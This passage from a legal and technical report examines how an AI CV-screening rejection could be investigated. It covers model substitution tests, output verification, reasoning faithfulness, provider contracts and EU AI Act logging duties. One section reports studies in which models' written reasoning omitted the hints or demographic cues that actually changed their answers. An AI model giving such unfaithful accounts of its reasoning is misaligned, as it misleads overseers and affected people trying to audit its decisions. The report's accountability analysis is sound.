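A replay that reaches a different model is a much bigger problem than rounding. The model name in the vendor's log may refer to a version that the provider has since retired, or it may now point to another model. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. An old request replayed under the old name would then have returned the new model's answer. Together AI listed the switch in its public changelog, but a vendor that didn't read the changelog could have missed it.

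Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected the Together AI switch by monitoring responses to very short prompts at temperature zero, using prompts for which two candidates for the first output token were almost tied. A small change to the model breaks the tie, so a few repeated requests can reveal it. Over 23 days of daily checks, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints.

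An earlier study by part of the same group, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), used the token probabilities that some APIs return with an answer. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to endpoints at ten providers and compared the probabilities of the first token from one day to the next. In more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, almost all involving open-weight models and none at the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

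Neither method can distinguish a new model from new chips or software. Only 23% of the endpoints that the earlier study could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned the necessary probabilities. The methods would still help a vendor judge whether a replay on day 200 was likely to reach the same model as the original request. Hourly checks with the 2026 method would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year, but they would have to start before the dispute because the test needs a baseline.

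A request may also have gone to a fallback model on day 0 if the first model declined it or failed to respond, so the log has to record both the model the software first called and the model that answered. The model provider can also misroute requests, and its customer may have no way of knowing. Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025 affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

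The model provider's additions are harder to determine. The provider may have removed an instruction by day 200 that it inserted on day 0, and an updated filter might block a request that it once allowed. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that honest providers choose default system prompts, temperatures and repetition penalties, usually without documenting them. Its researchers had earlier found that one model developer's own endpoint penalized tokens that had already appeared in an answer. The vendor could therefore save every word it sent and still lack settings that shaped the reply.

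Document search results can change as well. The employer may have replaced the job description, and even if the documents are unchanged, the search software may rank their passages differently. Many such systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that these numbers also vary with batch size, the number of texts processed together. The differences were around 0.0001 in one common number format, but reached 0.03 with a type of compression whose results depend on the other texts in the batch. A shift of that size could reverse the ranking of two passages with nearly equal scores.

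Tool calls have the same weakness. If the register of licence holders was down on day 0 and works on day 200, a live replay will find the licence and make the original result look inexplicable. Investigators should therefore use the stored passages and tool results instead of fetching new ones. This replay tests only the model, so they have to use the vendor's logs to check the search and the lookup separately.

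### Did the named model produce the answer?

So far we have assumed that the log names the correct model, at least for day 0. *One Token Is Enough*, a 2026 paper on identifying models from their output, notes that nothing in an API exchange proves that the advertised model produced the answer.

A reseller can save money by replacing the model a customer requested with a cheaper model, an older version or a heavily compressed copy. The test in *One Token Is Enough* detects this by repeating simple requests, such as asking for a random number between 1 and 100. Each model returns some numbers more often than others, in a pattern that a substitute is unlikely to match.

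A more general test compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took one set from an API and generated the other with the model's published weights. They then estimated the distance between the two sets, known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

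The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. If the same model produced both sets of answers, A and B, an answer in A is about as similar to those in B as to the others in A, so comparing the sets gives a result close to zero.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of simulated trials. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. They found that 11 differed from the published weights. Compression or a faulty setting could cause such a difference, so it does not prove that a provider swapped the model. But some endpoints differed from the real Llama as much as a different model would.

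*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers do not offer it. Of 24 endpoints at three such services, 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with the known patterns of other models. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers. The study excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure, so its failure rate is weak evidence about vendors that buy from an official seller.

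A provider that uses a different model for only some of its answers is harder to catch. In the *API-TAIL* experiments, a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, and two older tests, one adapted from Gao and colleagues, never detected the substitution. The new method measures how unlikely each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It corrects for shifts that affect all the answers, such as a different temperature, and then counts the answers that remain very unusual.

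This worked much better. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings, the method detected the 10% substitution in at least 69% of simulated audits. It wrongly flagged endpoints that had made no substitution at most 6.9% of the time. In one combination it detected nothing, because the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. An overloaded provider could plausibly fall back on an older release.

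These tests need many answers, and most also need a trusted copy of the model. They can show on day 200 that an endpoint is suspect, but not which model wrote a particular answer on day 0. If the vendor buys directly from the model's developer, substitution is probably one of the less likely explanations for the candidate's rejection. It deserves more attention if the vendor used a reseller.

### Checking a stored answer without generating it again

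Investigators with a copy of the model can avoid some of the problems of replay by feeding it the stored request and answer together and checking, at each position, whether it would have picked the recorded token. One different token then cannot change the rest of the text, because the model always continues from the recorded words.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for cases where the provider and the verifier share the random seed. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, both sides get the same noise, so only rounding can make an honest provider's choice differ from the verifier's. In the paper's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When a token did not match, the method measured how far its total fell below that of the verifier's choice,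 so an implausible token counted far more than a near-tie.

With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly tell a model from a copy compressed to four bits per parameter. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect, because even a wrongly configured model picks the expected token most of the time. A CV screener might return a score and two sentences, which would be weak evidence of a subtle fault, although a completely different model would probably be detectable from fewer tokens.

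A second version of the method can detect the same compression from as few as two tokens. The provider stores a small numerical fingerprint of the model's internal state as the model generates the answer, and the verifier compares it with its own fingerprint. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that such fingerprints show only that the text and the internal state are consistent. A dishonest provider could write any answer, run it through the right model and store a fingerprint that matches perfectly. A tamper-evident log can also show that nobody altered the text after storage, but not that the model produced it.

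Both versions require the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on closed models. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle solve this problem, because they let a provider prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights, but they are far too slow for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. For a closed model, the authority would have to ask the model provider to run the check, even if the provider was under suspicion.

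### Reasoning text as evidence of the cause

OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold the full text of a model's reasoning from developers, who might otherwise look there to find out why the model rejected the candidate. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to summaries with its Claude 4 models in 2025. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone who runs it can read the whole text.

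Access to a model's reasoning can also depend on who sells the model. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) could not monitor two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock because the API hid the models' reasoning.

Even the full text may leave out the real cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, an investigator reading the reasoning would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that changed it.

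Another 2025 experiment, Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, is closer to the candidate's situation. Models assessed CVs that differed only in details suggesting the applicant's race or gender. When the prompts included realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so current rates may differ.

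Reasoning text can still help. If the request contains the licence but the reasoning includes "no licence found on the CV", investigators know that the model misread the document at some point and can look for the reason. They should treat the sentence as a lead and test it.

The best test available to most investigators is to change one part of the request at a time and run each version many times, perhaps 100. They might move the licence to the top of the CV, replace the old job description with the current one, or remove the candidate's name. If 97 of 100 answers call the candidate unsuitable with the old job description and only 4 do with the current one, the old description very probably caused the negative answers. This test shows which input affected the answer, but not how the model processed it.

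Such a test could miss the cascades that Neumann and Singh describe. An outdated job description and an unusual CV layout might cause harm only in combination, so investigators would have to test them together. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, add that different inputs can lead to the same output, which makes it hard to trace a result to a single source. A lost page and a misread page could both produce "no licence", and investigators could tell which had happened only from the stored request.

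### What each side can establish

The table covers cases where the records still exist and the model is closed. In the first column, the employer (the deployer) has access to the vendor's logs.

| Question | Employer with the vendor's logs | Model provider alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the vendor send and receive? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and each copy is a check on the other |
| Did the file conversion or document search lose something? | Yes | No | Yes |
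| What full text did the model receive? | No, if the provider added instructions | Yes, if it recorded its additions | Yes |
| Which model version and filters ran? | Only what the API reported | Yes, if it recorded them | Yes |
| Does the model usually answer this way? | Roughly, while the version is available | Yes, if it kept the version and settings | Yes |
| Can anyone reproduce the exact answer? | No | Only with the seed and the technical record | The same, with the vendor's copy to confirm the match |
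| What did the hidden reasoning contain? | A summary at most | The full text, if stored | The full text, if stored |
| Which part of the input changed the result? | Partly, by varying the vendor's own text | Partly, by varying the text it received | Largely, by testing every step, but not how the model processed it |
| Why did the employer reject her? | Yes, if the recruiter recorded the reasons | No | Yes, if the recruiter recorded the reasons |

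## How contracts divide the duty to keep and share records

The employer can get the fullest answers only if the vendor and the model provider hand over the records they hold, so on day 200 its lawyers will want to know whether either company promised to do so. The relevant contracts are the employer's with the vendor and the vendor's with the model provider, and the candidate is not a party to either.

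A vendor that signs up online accepts the model provider's standard terms. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a main agreement, product and usage policies, and a data processing addendum (DPA), which governs personal data such as the text of a CV. These documents cover security, payment and copyright in detail but contain very little that would help anyone find out what happened to a particular candidate.

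### Owning an output without having it

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer keeps its rights in the inputs and owns the outputs. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has the same rule. The wording is unchanged in the January 2026 version, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks changes to the agreement. Both companies also treat inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information.

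The vendor therefore owns the sentence describing the candidate as unsuitable. But neither company's terms let a customer demand a copy of the provider's log during the contract. If the vendor's software discarded the answer after reading the score, the vendor no longer has a copy of the text it owns.

It is less clear who owns the other records of an exchange. Anthropic defines outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs". A filter result hardly fits that definition, and lawyers could argue about whether hidden reasoning does. In an addendum for US government customers, OpenAI classifies metadata and usage data separately from customer content. A vendor that asked for its data might receive only the CV text and the answer, which it could have stored itself, and not the items that only the model provider can record.

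The confidentiality terms can even work against preservation, because Anthropic must promptly destroy a customer's confidential information on request, except for automatic backups and anything it keeps to comply with the law. A vendor worried about the candidate's complaint could ask Anthropic to delete its copy, and Anthropic would have to do so unless it had a legal duty to keep it.

A customer has a right to a copy when the contract ends. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* gives it 30 days to ask for all the data "submitted through the Services", which covers the CV but does not clearly cover the model's answer. OpenAI (2025) will return personal data on the customer's instruction, which includes an answer about a named candidate. In either case, the vendor would have to end its contract to use the right, and by day 45 routine deletion would probably have left nothing to return.

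While the contract runs, both companies help customers respond to data protection requests, such as a request for a copy of one's data. Anthropic promises "reasonable and timely assistance", and OpenAI promises suitable technical and organisational measures as far as possible, but neither specifies a number of days. If the candidate writes to the model provider directly, either company can redirect her to its customer, the vendor, which she may not have heard of.

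### The customer must check the outputs

Anthropic makes the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit the customer's purpose and whether a human should review them. The customer must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy. For agentic features, in which the model acts on someone's behalf, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also require the customer to set limits and review what the system does.

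The model providers may monitor use, but they do not promise customers that they will. OpenAI's agreement allows it to use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for their own and their users' inputs and for the models' outputs, while AWS "may" run automated checks. If a vendor's screening product rejected people who held the right licence, the vendor could not complain that its model provider had failed to notice.

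Contracts mostly let the provider request information from the customer. Anthropic's customers must cooperate when Anthropic reasonably asks how they use the service, and AWS's *Service Terms* require customers to supply material about their content so that AWS can verify compliance. The customer has no matching right to ask how the provider handled a particular request.

### Audits and incident notices cover security

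Both companies allow audits, but an employer may not be able to use one to investigate the rejection. Anthropic lets a customer audit its controls and its compliance with the DPA, at the customer's expense and normally no more than once a year. The two sides must first agree on the scope. The customer may use the results only to meet its regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic complies with the DPA, so using them as evidence in a dispute with a candidate would be risky.

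An audit of OpenAI must be necessary to confirm that it processes personal data as agreed. Where the law allows, OpenAI may offer a summary of an outside auditor's report instead, and it treats all audit results as its confidential information. Such an audit could establish that OpenAI deletes its logs after 30 days, but it would be unsuitable for finding out what the model answered in a particular exchange.

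The vendor can run its own tests, though OpenAI forbids customers to "attempt to discover the source code or underlying components" of its services. Sending the candidate's CV 100 times is ordinary use, but a test designed to extract a hidden system message comes closer to breaching that term, and a cautious vendor would ask permission first.

The duties to report incidents also focus on security. Anthropic must notify the customer within 48 hours of becoming aware of a security breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data. OpenAI must do so "without undue delay". The customer must report a compromised account. If the model wrongly states that a candidate has no licence, there has been no security breach, so none of these duties applies. Neither the model provider nor the vendor has to tell the other about a pattern of wrong answers.

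### What the caps and indemnities pay for

Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI has a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. AWS's cap, as ConductAtlas quotes it, is based only on what the customer paid for the service that caused the liability.

Suppose the vendor spends €2,000 a month on a model, and a fault in the model leads to 300 wrongful rejections that cost the vendor €200,000. The cap would normally limit the vendor's claim to €24,000, a year's spending on the model. The vendor might well recover nothing, because Anthropic does not warrant that outputs are accurate, and OpenAI promises only that its services will materially match their documentation.

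An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a claim by a third party. OpenAI and Anthropic indemnify customers only against claims over intellectual property, such as copyright. Their indemnities do not cover a job candidate's claim that an employer treated her unfairly.

Customers give wider indemnities. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer covers claims related to its application or its content. Anthropic's customers cover claims related to their inputs, except where Anthropic itself broke the law. If the candidate sued the model provider over the screening of her CV, the provider would probably require the vendor to cover the claim. The usual liability cap would not apply, since OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt indemnities from it.

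These terms affect who has a reason to keep records. The model provider faces little contractual risk from a wrong CV score, so it gains little by storing the evidence. The vendor faces much more risk, and may also need records to claim under OpenAI's indemnity, which does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant filter or safety feature. A vendor without a log of its settings could have trouble proving that the filter was on.

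OpenAI's older *Business Terms* required a company seeking an indemnity to cooperate in investigating the claim, "including preserving and sharing the applicable Customer Content". The May 2025 agreement still requires reasonable cooperation but omits those words. The old duty applied only to indemnity claims, so it would not have helped the candidate directly, but it shows that OpenAI's lawyers had thought about preserving prompts and outputs and had found a short way to require it.

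### The missing duties

The table covers each company's main agreement and DPA, along with OpenAI's service terms. "No clause" means these documents do not cover the point, though a law or a separately negotiated contract could.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns inputs and outputs? | Customer | Customer |
| Who must check outputs before use? | Customer | Customer |
| Can the customer demand the provider's logs during the contract? | No clause | No clause |
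| Can it get data back when the contract ends? | Yes, personal data | Yes, data submitted through the service |
| Do audit rights extend to a single output? | No, they cover data processing | No, they cover controls and data processing |
| When must the provider report a security breach? | Without undue delay | Within 48 hours |
| Must either side report a harmful output to the other? | No clause | No clause |
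| Must the provider preserve records after an outsider complains? | No clause | No clause |
| Is there a deadline for helping to investigate an output? | No clause | No clause |
| Must the provider announce a model change? | Only if it materially reduces functionality | No clause |
| Must it report a fault that affected past outputs? | No clause | No clause |
| What is the general liability cap? | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
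| Which claims does the provider's indemnity cover? | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

The lack of a duty to preserve records would probably hurt the candidate most. Anthropic may keep data after a contract ends if it needs the data to resolve "a dispute between the parties", but the candidate's dispute is with the employer, which is not one of those parties. OpenAI deletes customer content within 30 days of the end of the contract unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. A vendor that changed model providers during a dispute could therefore lose conversations it had left on OpenAI's servers, unless it exported them first.

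The terms on model changes cover only future use of the service. OpenAI must tell customers if an update materially reduces what a service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made the model stricter about professional licences might cause it to reject many more candidates without reducing what the service can do. AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material functionality, with exceptions for emergencies and legal problems, but a model's answers can change while it remains available.

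Past faults matter more to an investigator. After Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025, for example, customers needed to know which of their requests had gone wrong. The standard terms do not oblige a provider to tell them. A provider may publish a general account of a fault, as Anthropic did, but an employer cannot tell from it whether to review a particular rejection.

### Vendors pass the terms along

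The employer may have to accept the model provider's terms without ever negotiating with it. Hyland sells software that can use models on Amazon Bedrock. Its *Additional AI Terms* (2026) link to AWS's terms and the model maker's terms, and apply both to customers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that a model may come with its seller's own licence agreement. An employer that bought such a product would have to follow two links, and perhaps a third to the right model, to find out what it had accepted.

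BRYTER's *Addendum Claude* (2026) supplements the German software company's data processing agreement with customers who use Claude in its BEAMON AI product. Customers can at least learn from it which model provider is involved. But data protection addenda like this one mainly cover who may process personal data and how they must protect it, so an employer that wants a complete record of each decision has to ask for that separately.

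The vendor can keep its own log, so it could promise the employer more than the model provider promises the vendor. But it cannot honestly promise to supply the provider's filter records or hidden reasoning unless the provider has agreed to release them.

### What stronger buyers obtain

The US government has far more bargaining power than a CV-screening vendor. In April 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for US agencies, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement with several better terms for agencies. OpenAI must report a breach of personal data within 72 hours and cannot materially reduce a service without the government's consent. Agencies do not have to indemnify OpenAI or go to arbitration.

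The approved documents still give agencies no right to OpenAI's logs and impose no duty to preserve evidence about an output. They come closest to a logging duty in an addendum for a secured government version of the API. Under one of the addendum's options for identifying users, the customer logs each login. Those records would help establish who used the system, but not what the model answered. An agency may have further rights under its own procurement contract.

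Anthropic warrants in the federal version of its *Commercial Terms of Service* that it developed its services, and intends them to operate, in accordance with the model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits. The ordinary terms have no such warranty. An agency could point to the card if a model behaved very differently from its description, but it would need records to prove the difference.

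OpenAI asks for more when it is the buyer. Its *Supplier Security Measures* require suppliers to create and retain audit records for all the systems they use to deliver their services. After a security incident, OpenAI can recover certain costs from the supplier and decides what affected people are told and when. The audit records are security records and would not necessarily include the text of a model's answers. Even so, OpenAI evidently considers it normal to require suppliers to keep logs.

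### Can contracts solve the problem?

There is a good case for using contracts to set record-keeping duties. The companies know their own systems better than a legislator does, and they can list the exact fields to log. They can also agree on a duty quickly, in any country, for uses that no AI law covers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms allow such additions. In OpenAI's agreement, a signed order form takes priority over the other terms, so a large customer could include a duty to preserve records in that form. Anthropic accepts amendments signed by both sides.

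Small customers have much less room to negotiate. A vendor that clicks "I agree" gets the standard terms, and under OpenAI's agreement any extra terms in the vendor's purchase order are void. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas counted 872 provisions across eight AI platforms in June 2026 and observed that the provider's terms become the terms on which the customer's product operates, which seems about right for a small vendor.

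Customers with bargaining power do not always use it to get better records. The large customers that pushed Anthropic to change its retention rule in 2026 wanted it to hold less of their data. Customers who negotiate hard over records often want to limit what others can see, which may be the opposite of what a future complainant wants.

The candidate cannot bargain at all. OpenAI's agreement with the vendor rules out rights for third parties, so neither she nor the employer could enforce even a perfect logging clause in it. The vendor could choose not to insist on the clause, perhaps because the log would embarrass it.

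Damages for breach of a logging duty are also hard to calculate. The vendor would have to show what it lost because a record was missing, without knowing whether that record might have helped or harmed its case. With damages capped at 12 months' fees, the threat of a claim may not persuade a model provider to build a new archive.

Contracts between the employer and the vendor are much more promising. The vendor can store most of the decision record, competes for the employer's business, and has to answer the employer's questions if it wants to keep the account. A well-drafted agreement between them would solve much of the evidence problem even if the model provider never changed its terms.

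### Six terms for the employer

The employer in the CV case could ask its vendor for terms like these:

1. For every candidate, the vendor stores the text it extracted from the CV, the full request and answer, the model name and settings, the document searches and tool results, any filter message, and the final score and cut-off. It files them under one candidate number and keeps them for 24 months.
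2. Within one working day of learning of a complaint, the vendor stops deleting records about that candidate. It saves any copy still in its account with the model provider and asks the provider in writing to preserve its own records. Only the employer can lift this hold.
3. Within five working days of a request, the vendor gives the employer the complete record in a form that people can read without the vendor's software. Within ten, it answers questions and runs any reasonable tests. The employer may share the results with the candidate, a court or an authority.
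4. The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model or its own prompt, or as much notice as the model provider allows. If it learns of a fault that may have affected past results, it tells the employer within three working days and lists the candidates concerned.
5. The vendor names the model provider and any cloud platform, states which retention settings it uses, and lists the records that it cannot obtain from them.
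6. If the vendor cannot produce a record that it agreed to keep, it pays for a new human review of the candidate and for the extra costs that the gap causes in any dispute. The liability cap does not apply to these payments.

The 24-month period in the first term is a choice, not a legal standard. It has to be long enough to cover a slow complaint and an authority's request, but data protection law does not allow a company to keep CVs indefinitely just in case. An employer that receives most complaints within a few weeks might accept 12 months.

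In the candidate's case, the first and third terms would matter most, because they would let the employer open the stored request on day 200 and see whether the licence was there. The second term would come too late to save the model provider's ordinary log, but it would stop the vendor from deleting its own copy while the dispute was open. If the vendor later discovered that its file conversion had been dropping pages, the fourth term would help the employer find other affected candidates who never complained.

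Vendors will resist the sixth term, and a small employer may not get it. The employer could still choose a product that automatically exports every request and answer, which would provide much of the benefit of the first three terms without negotiation. But this would give the candidate no rights of her own. The employer and the vendor could agree to let candidates enforce the terms, but neither has much commercial reason to. None of the six terms requires the employer to record why its recruiter accepted the recommendation, either. Any duty to the candidate on these two points would have to come from the law.

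## What the EU AI Act requires each party to log and keep

The EU AI Act will require both the vendor and the employer to keep the CV screener's logs for at least six months, whatever their contract says. The duty covers only logs "under their control" and does not apply to a company that supplies only the model. These rules start on 2 December 2027 for CV screening, so until then the candidate depends on contracts and other laws.

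### Who is the system provider?

The vendor is the system provider because it sells the product under its own name, even though another company made the model. Article 3 also calls such a company a "downstream provider", a term that covers providers whose systems integrate another company's model under a contract.

Sources disagree about whether an employer that builds its own CV screener on an API is a provider or only a deployer. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3*, a compliance guide, a company that integrates another firm's model into its business processes is "almost always a deployer". For a CV screener this is very probably wrong. A company can be the provider of its system by putting it into service, even if it doesn't sell it. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), putting into service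 includes supply "for own use", so the employer would be both provider and deployer.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 support this reading, since Data Protection Report lists creating a CV-sifting agent among the steps that trigger a provider's duties. Schnurr (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, citing Article 25(1)(c), which places those duties on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The paper's example is a company that sends a job description and a batch of CVs to a general-purpose system through an API and gets back a ranked shortlist. The guide's claim holds better for employers that buy a finished product or use a model to summarise meetings, a use to which the high-risk duties do not apply anyway.

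An HR department is harder to classify if its staff use a general AI assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills, but rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the employer a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. If the assistant does not count as high-risk, the Act imposes no duty to log, even if a summary left out a candidate's licence and she was not hired as a result.

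An employer that buys a finished product can also become its provider later, by putting its own brand on it or by substantially modifying it. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment (its check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer takes a tool for screening entry-level applicants, uses it to assess staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are likely to make the retailer a provider. Lowering a cut-off on the vendor's settings page is a less clear case, though a vendor that offers the setting has presumably assessed it.

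When the employer becomes the provider, it takes on the duty to keep logs, but the logs may still be on the vendor's servers. Under Article 25(2), the vendor is no longer considered the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Since July 2026 the Act has listed what cooperation includes: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention logs. If the employer has only added its brand, the Act lets the two companies solve the problem by allocating the provider's duties differently in a contract.

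The vendor also makes the first decision on whether its product is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. If the vendor wrongly decides that the product is not high-risk, it may never build a proper log, and an authority that later corrects the mistake cannot create the missing records.

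### What the system must be able to record

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor its operation. How much the system must record depends on its intended purpose.

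Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. If a search wrongly finds no match, the system need not keep the image, so there may be nothing to examine later. Article 12 has no such list for CV screening, and it does not mention the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model version or the output.

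A vendor could therefore argue that it need only log the time, a candidate number, the model's name, the score and any error message. Such a log would reveal an outage or a sudden fall in average scores, but not that the file conversion had lost a page. There is a good argument that recruitment needs more, because the risks in Article 12 include risks to fundamental rights, and a vendor can hardly identify wrongful rejections without comparing CVs with results. This reading fits the article's purpose better, but the wording does not require it, and a vendor with a minimal log would have a defensible case until guidelines or a court settled the point.

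Article 12 requires that the system be able to keep logs, but does not expressly require anyone to switch logging on. Other articles partly fill this gap by requiring the vendor's instructions to describe, where relevant, how the employer can collect, store and interpret the logs, and by requiring the employer to follow those instructions. If the instructions present logging as optional, an employer might have an excuse for leaving it off.

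### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Article 19 requires the system provider to keep the logs that its system generates automatically, and Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

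Six months is a minimum, and an appropriate period for a hiring tool may well be longer, since rejected candidates can take time to complain or sue. But neither article explains how to choose the period, so many vendors will probably settle on six months.

Under Article 18, the vendor must keep its technical documentation available to authorities for much longer, until ten years after the system reaches the market. On day 200, an authority could read how the vendor designed its file conversion but have no record of what the software did to this candidate's CV.

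These duties mostly do not cover the recruiter's reasons, because the system does not generate them. If the product makes recruiters type a reason before they confirm a rejection, the entry might form part of the log. If they only click a button, the log will contain the click but not the reason. The Act requires the employer to assign competent people to oversee the system, but does not expressly require them to write down why they agreed with it.

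### When are logs "under their control"?

The Act does not define this phrase, although both retention duties depend on it. A sensible test is whether a company can read the logs, copy them and decide when to delete them. The table applies this test to several ways of supplying the CV screener.

| Arrangement | Vendor | Employer | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor hosts the product and the employer sees only results | Must keep the product's logs | Has few or no logs to keep | No duty under Articles 19 or 26(6) |
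| Vendor hosts the product and the employer can export logs | Must keep the product's logs | Must keep what it exports, and arguably has to export them | No duty under Articles 19 or 26(6) |
| Employer runs the vendor's software on its own servers | Must keep only logs that reach it | Must keep the logs | No duty under Articles 19 or 26(6) |
| Vendor runs an open-weight model itself | Must keep the logs, including any from the model | Depends on its access | Not involved in the request |
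| Employer builds its own screener on an API | Not involved | Must keep the logs, as provider and deployer | No duty under Articles 19 or 26(6) |
| Model provider sells its own screener | Not involved | Depends on its access | Must keep the logs, as system provider |

The model provider is usually neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, so the logging duties of those two parties do not cover the model provider's own logs. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that a company building on an API typically has no access to its supplier's logs, and that with cloud services it may have only partial access.

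If the vendor uses OpenAI's Responses API with storage on, it appears to control the stored responses, because it can retrieve each one while OpenAI keeps it. If these responses count as part of the screener's logs, the vendor would have to copy each one before it expired and keep the copy for the rest of the six months. The same reasoning applies to text that a vendor keeps in its own cloud account for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The vendor would find it hard to deny that it controlled the text, even if the monitoring needed it only briefly.

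Under zero data retention (ZDR), the model provider normally has no copy of the text for anyone to control. The Act does not forbid ZDR for high-risk systems, and the vendor can use it and still comply if its own software records enough. A vendor that chose ZDR and also discarded the text could not claim that the text was outside its control, because the text had passed through its own software. It would have to argue that Article 12 never required it to record the text.

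Every company could therefore comply while nobody held a full record. Suppose the vendor logs the complete request, the answer, the model's name and the final score, and keeps them for six months. The employer keeps the label it received, and the model provider stores no text. All three have met their logging duties, but nobody has the model's hidden reasoning, the text the model provider added or the recruiter's reasons. If a less detailed log satisfies Article 12, the CV text and the model's answer could be missing too.

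An authority might reply that a company controls any logs it could have obtained by contract. This reading would make the duty much stronger, but it fits poorly with the wording, which covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A duty to negotiate for access belongs more naturally under Article 25(4), which deals with written agreements with suppliers.

### What the model provider owes the vendor

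Article 53 has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. They must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do and to meet their own duties. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools needed for integration, and information about the training data. The maximum input size could help the vendor check whether a very long CV had exceeded the limit. But the listed items describe the model in general, so they could not show what happened to one request on day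 0.

Article 25(4) is more promising because it requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open-source.

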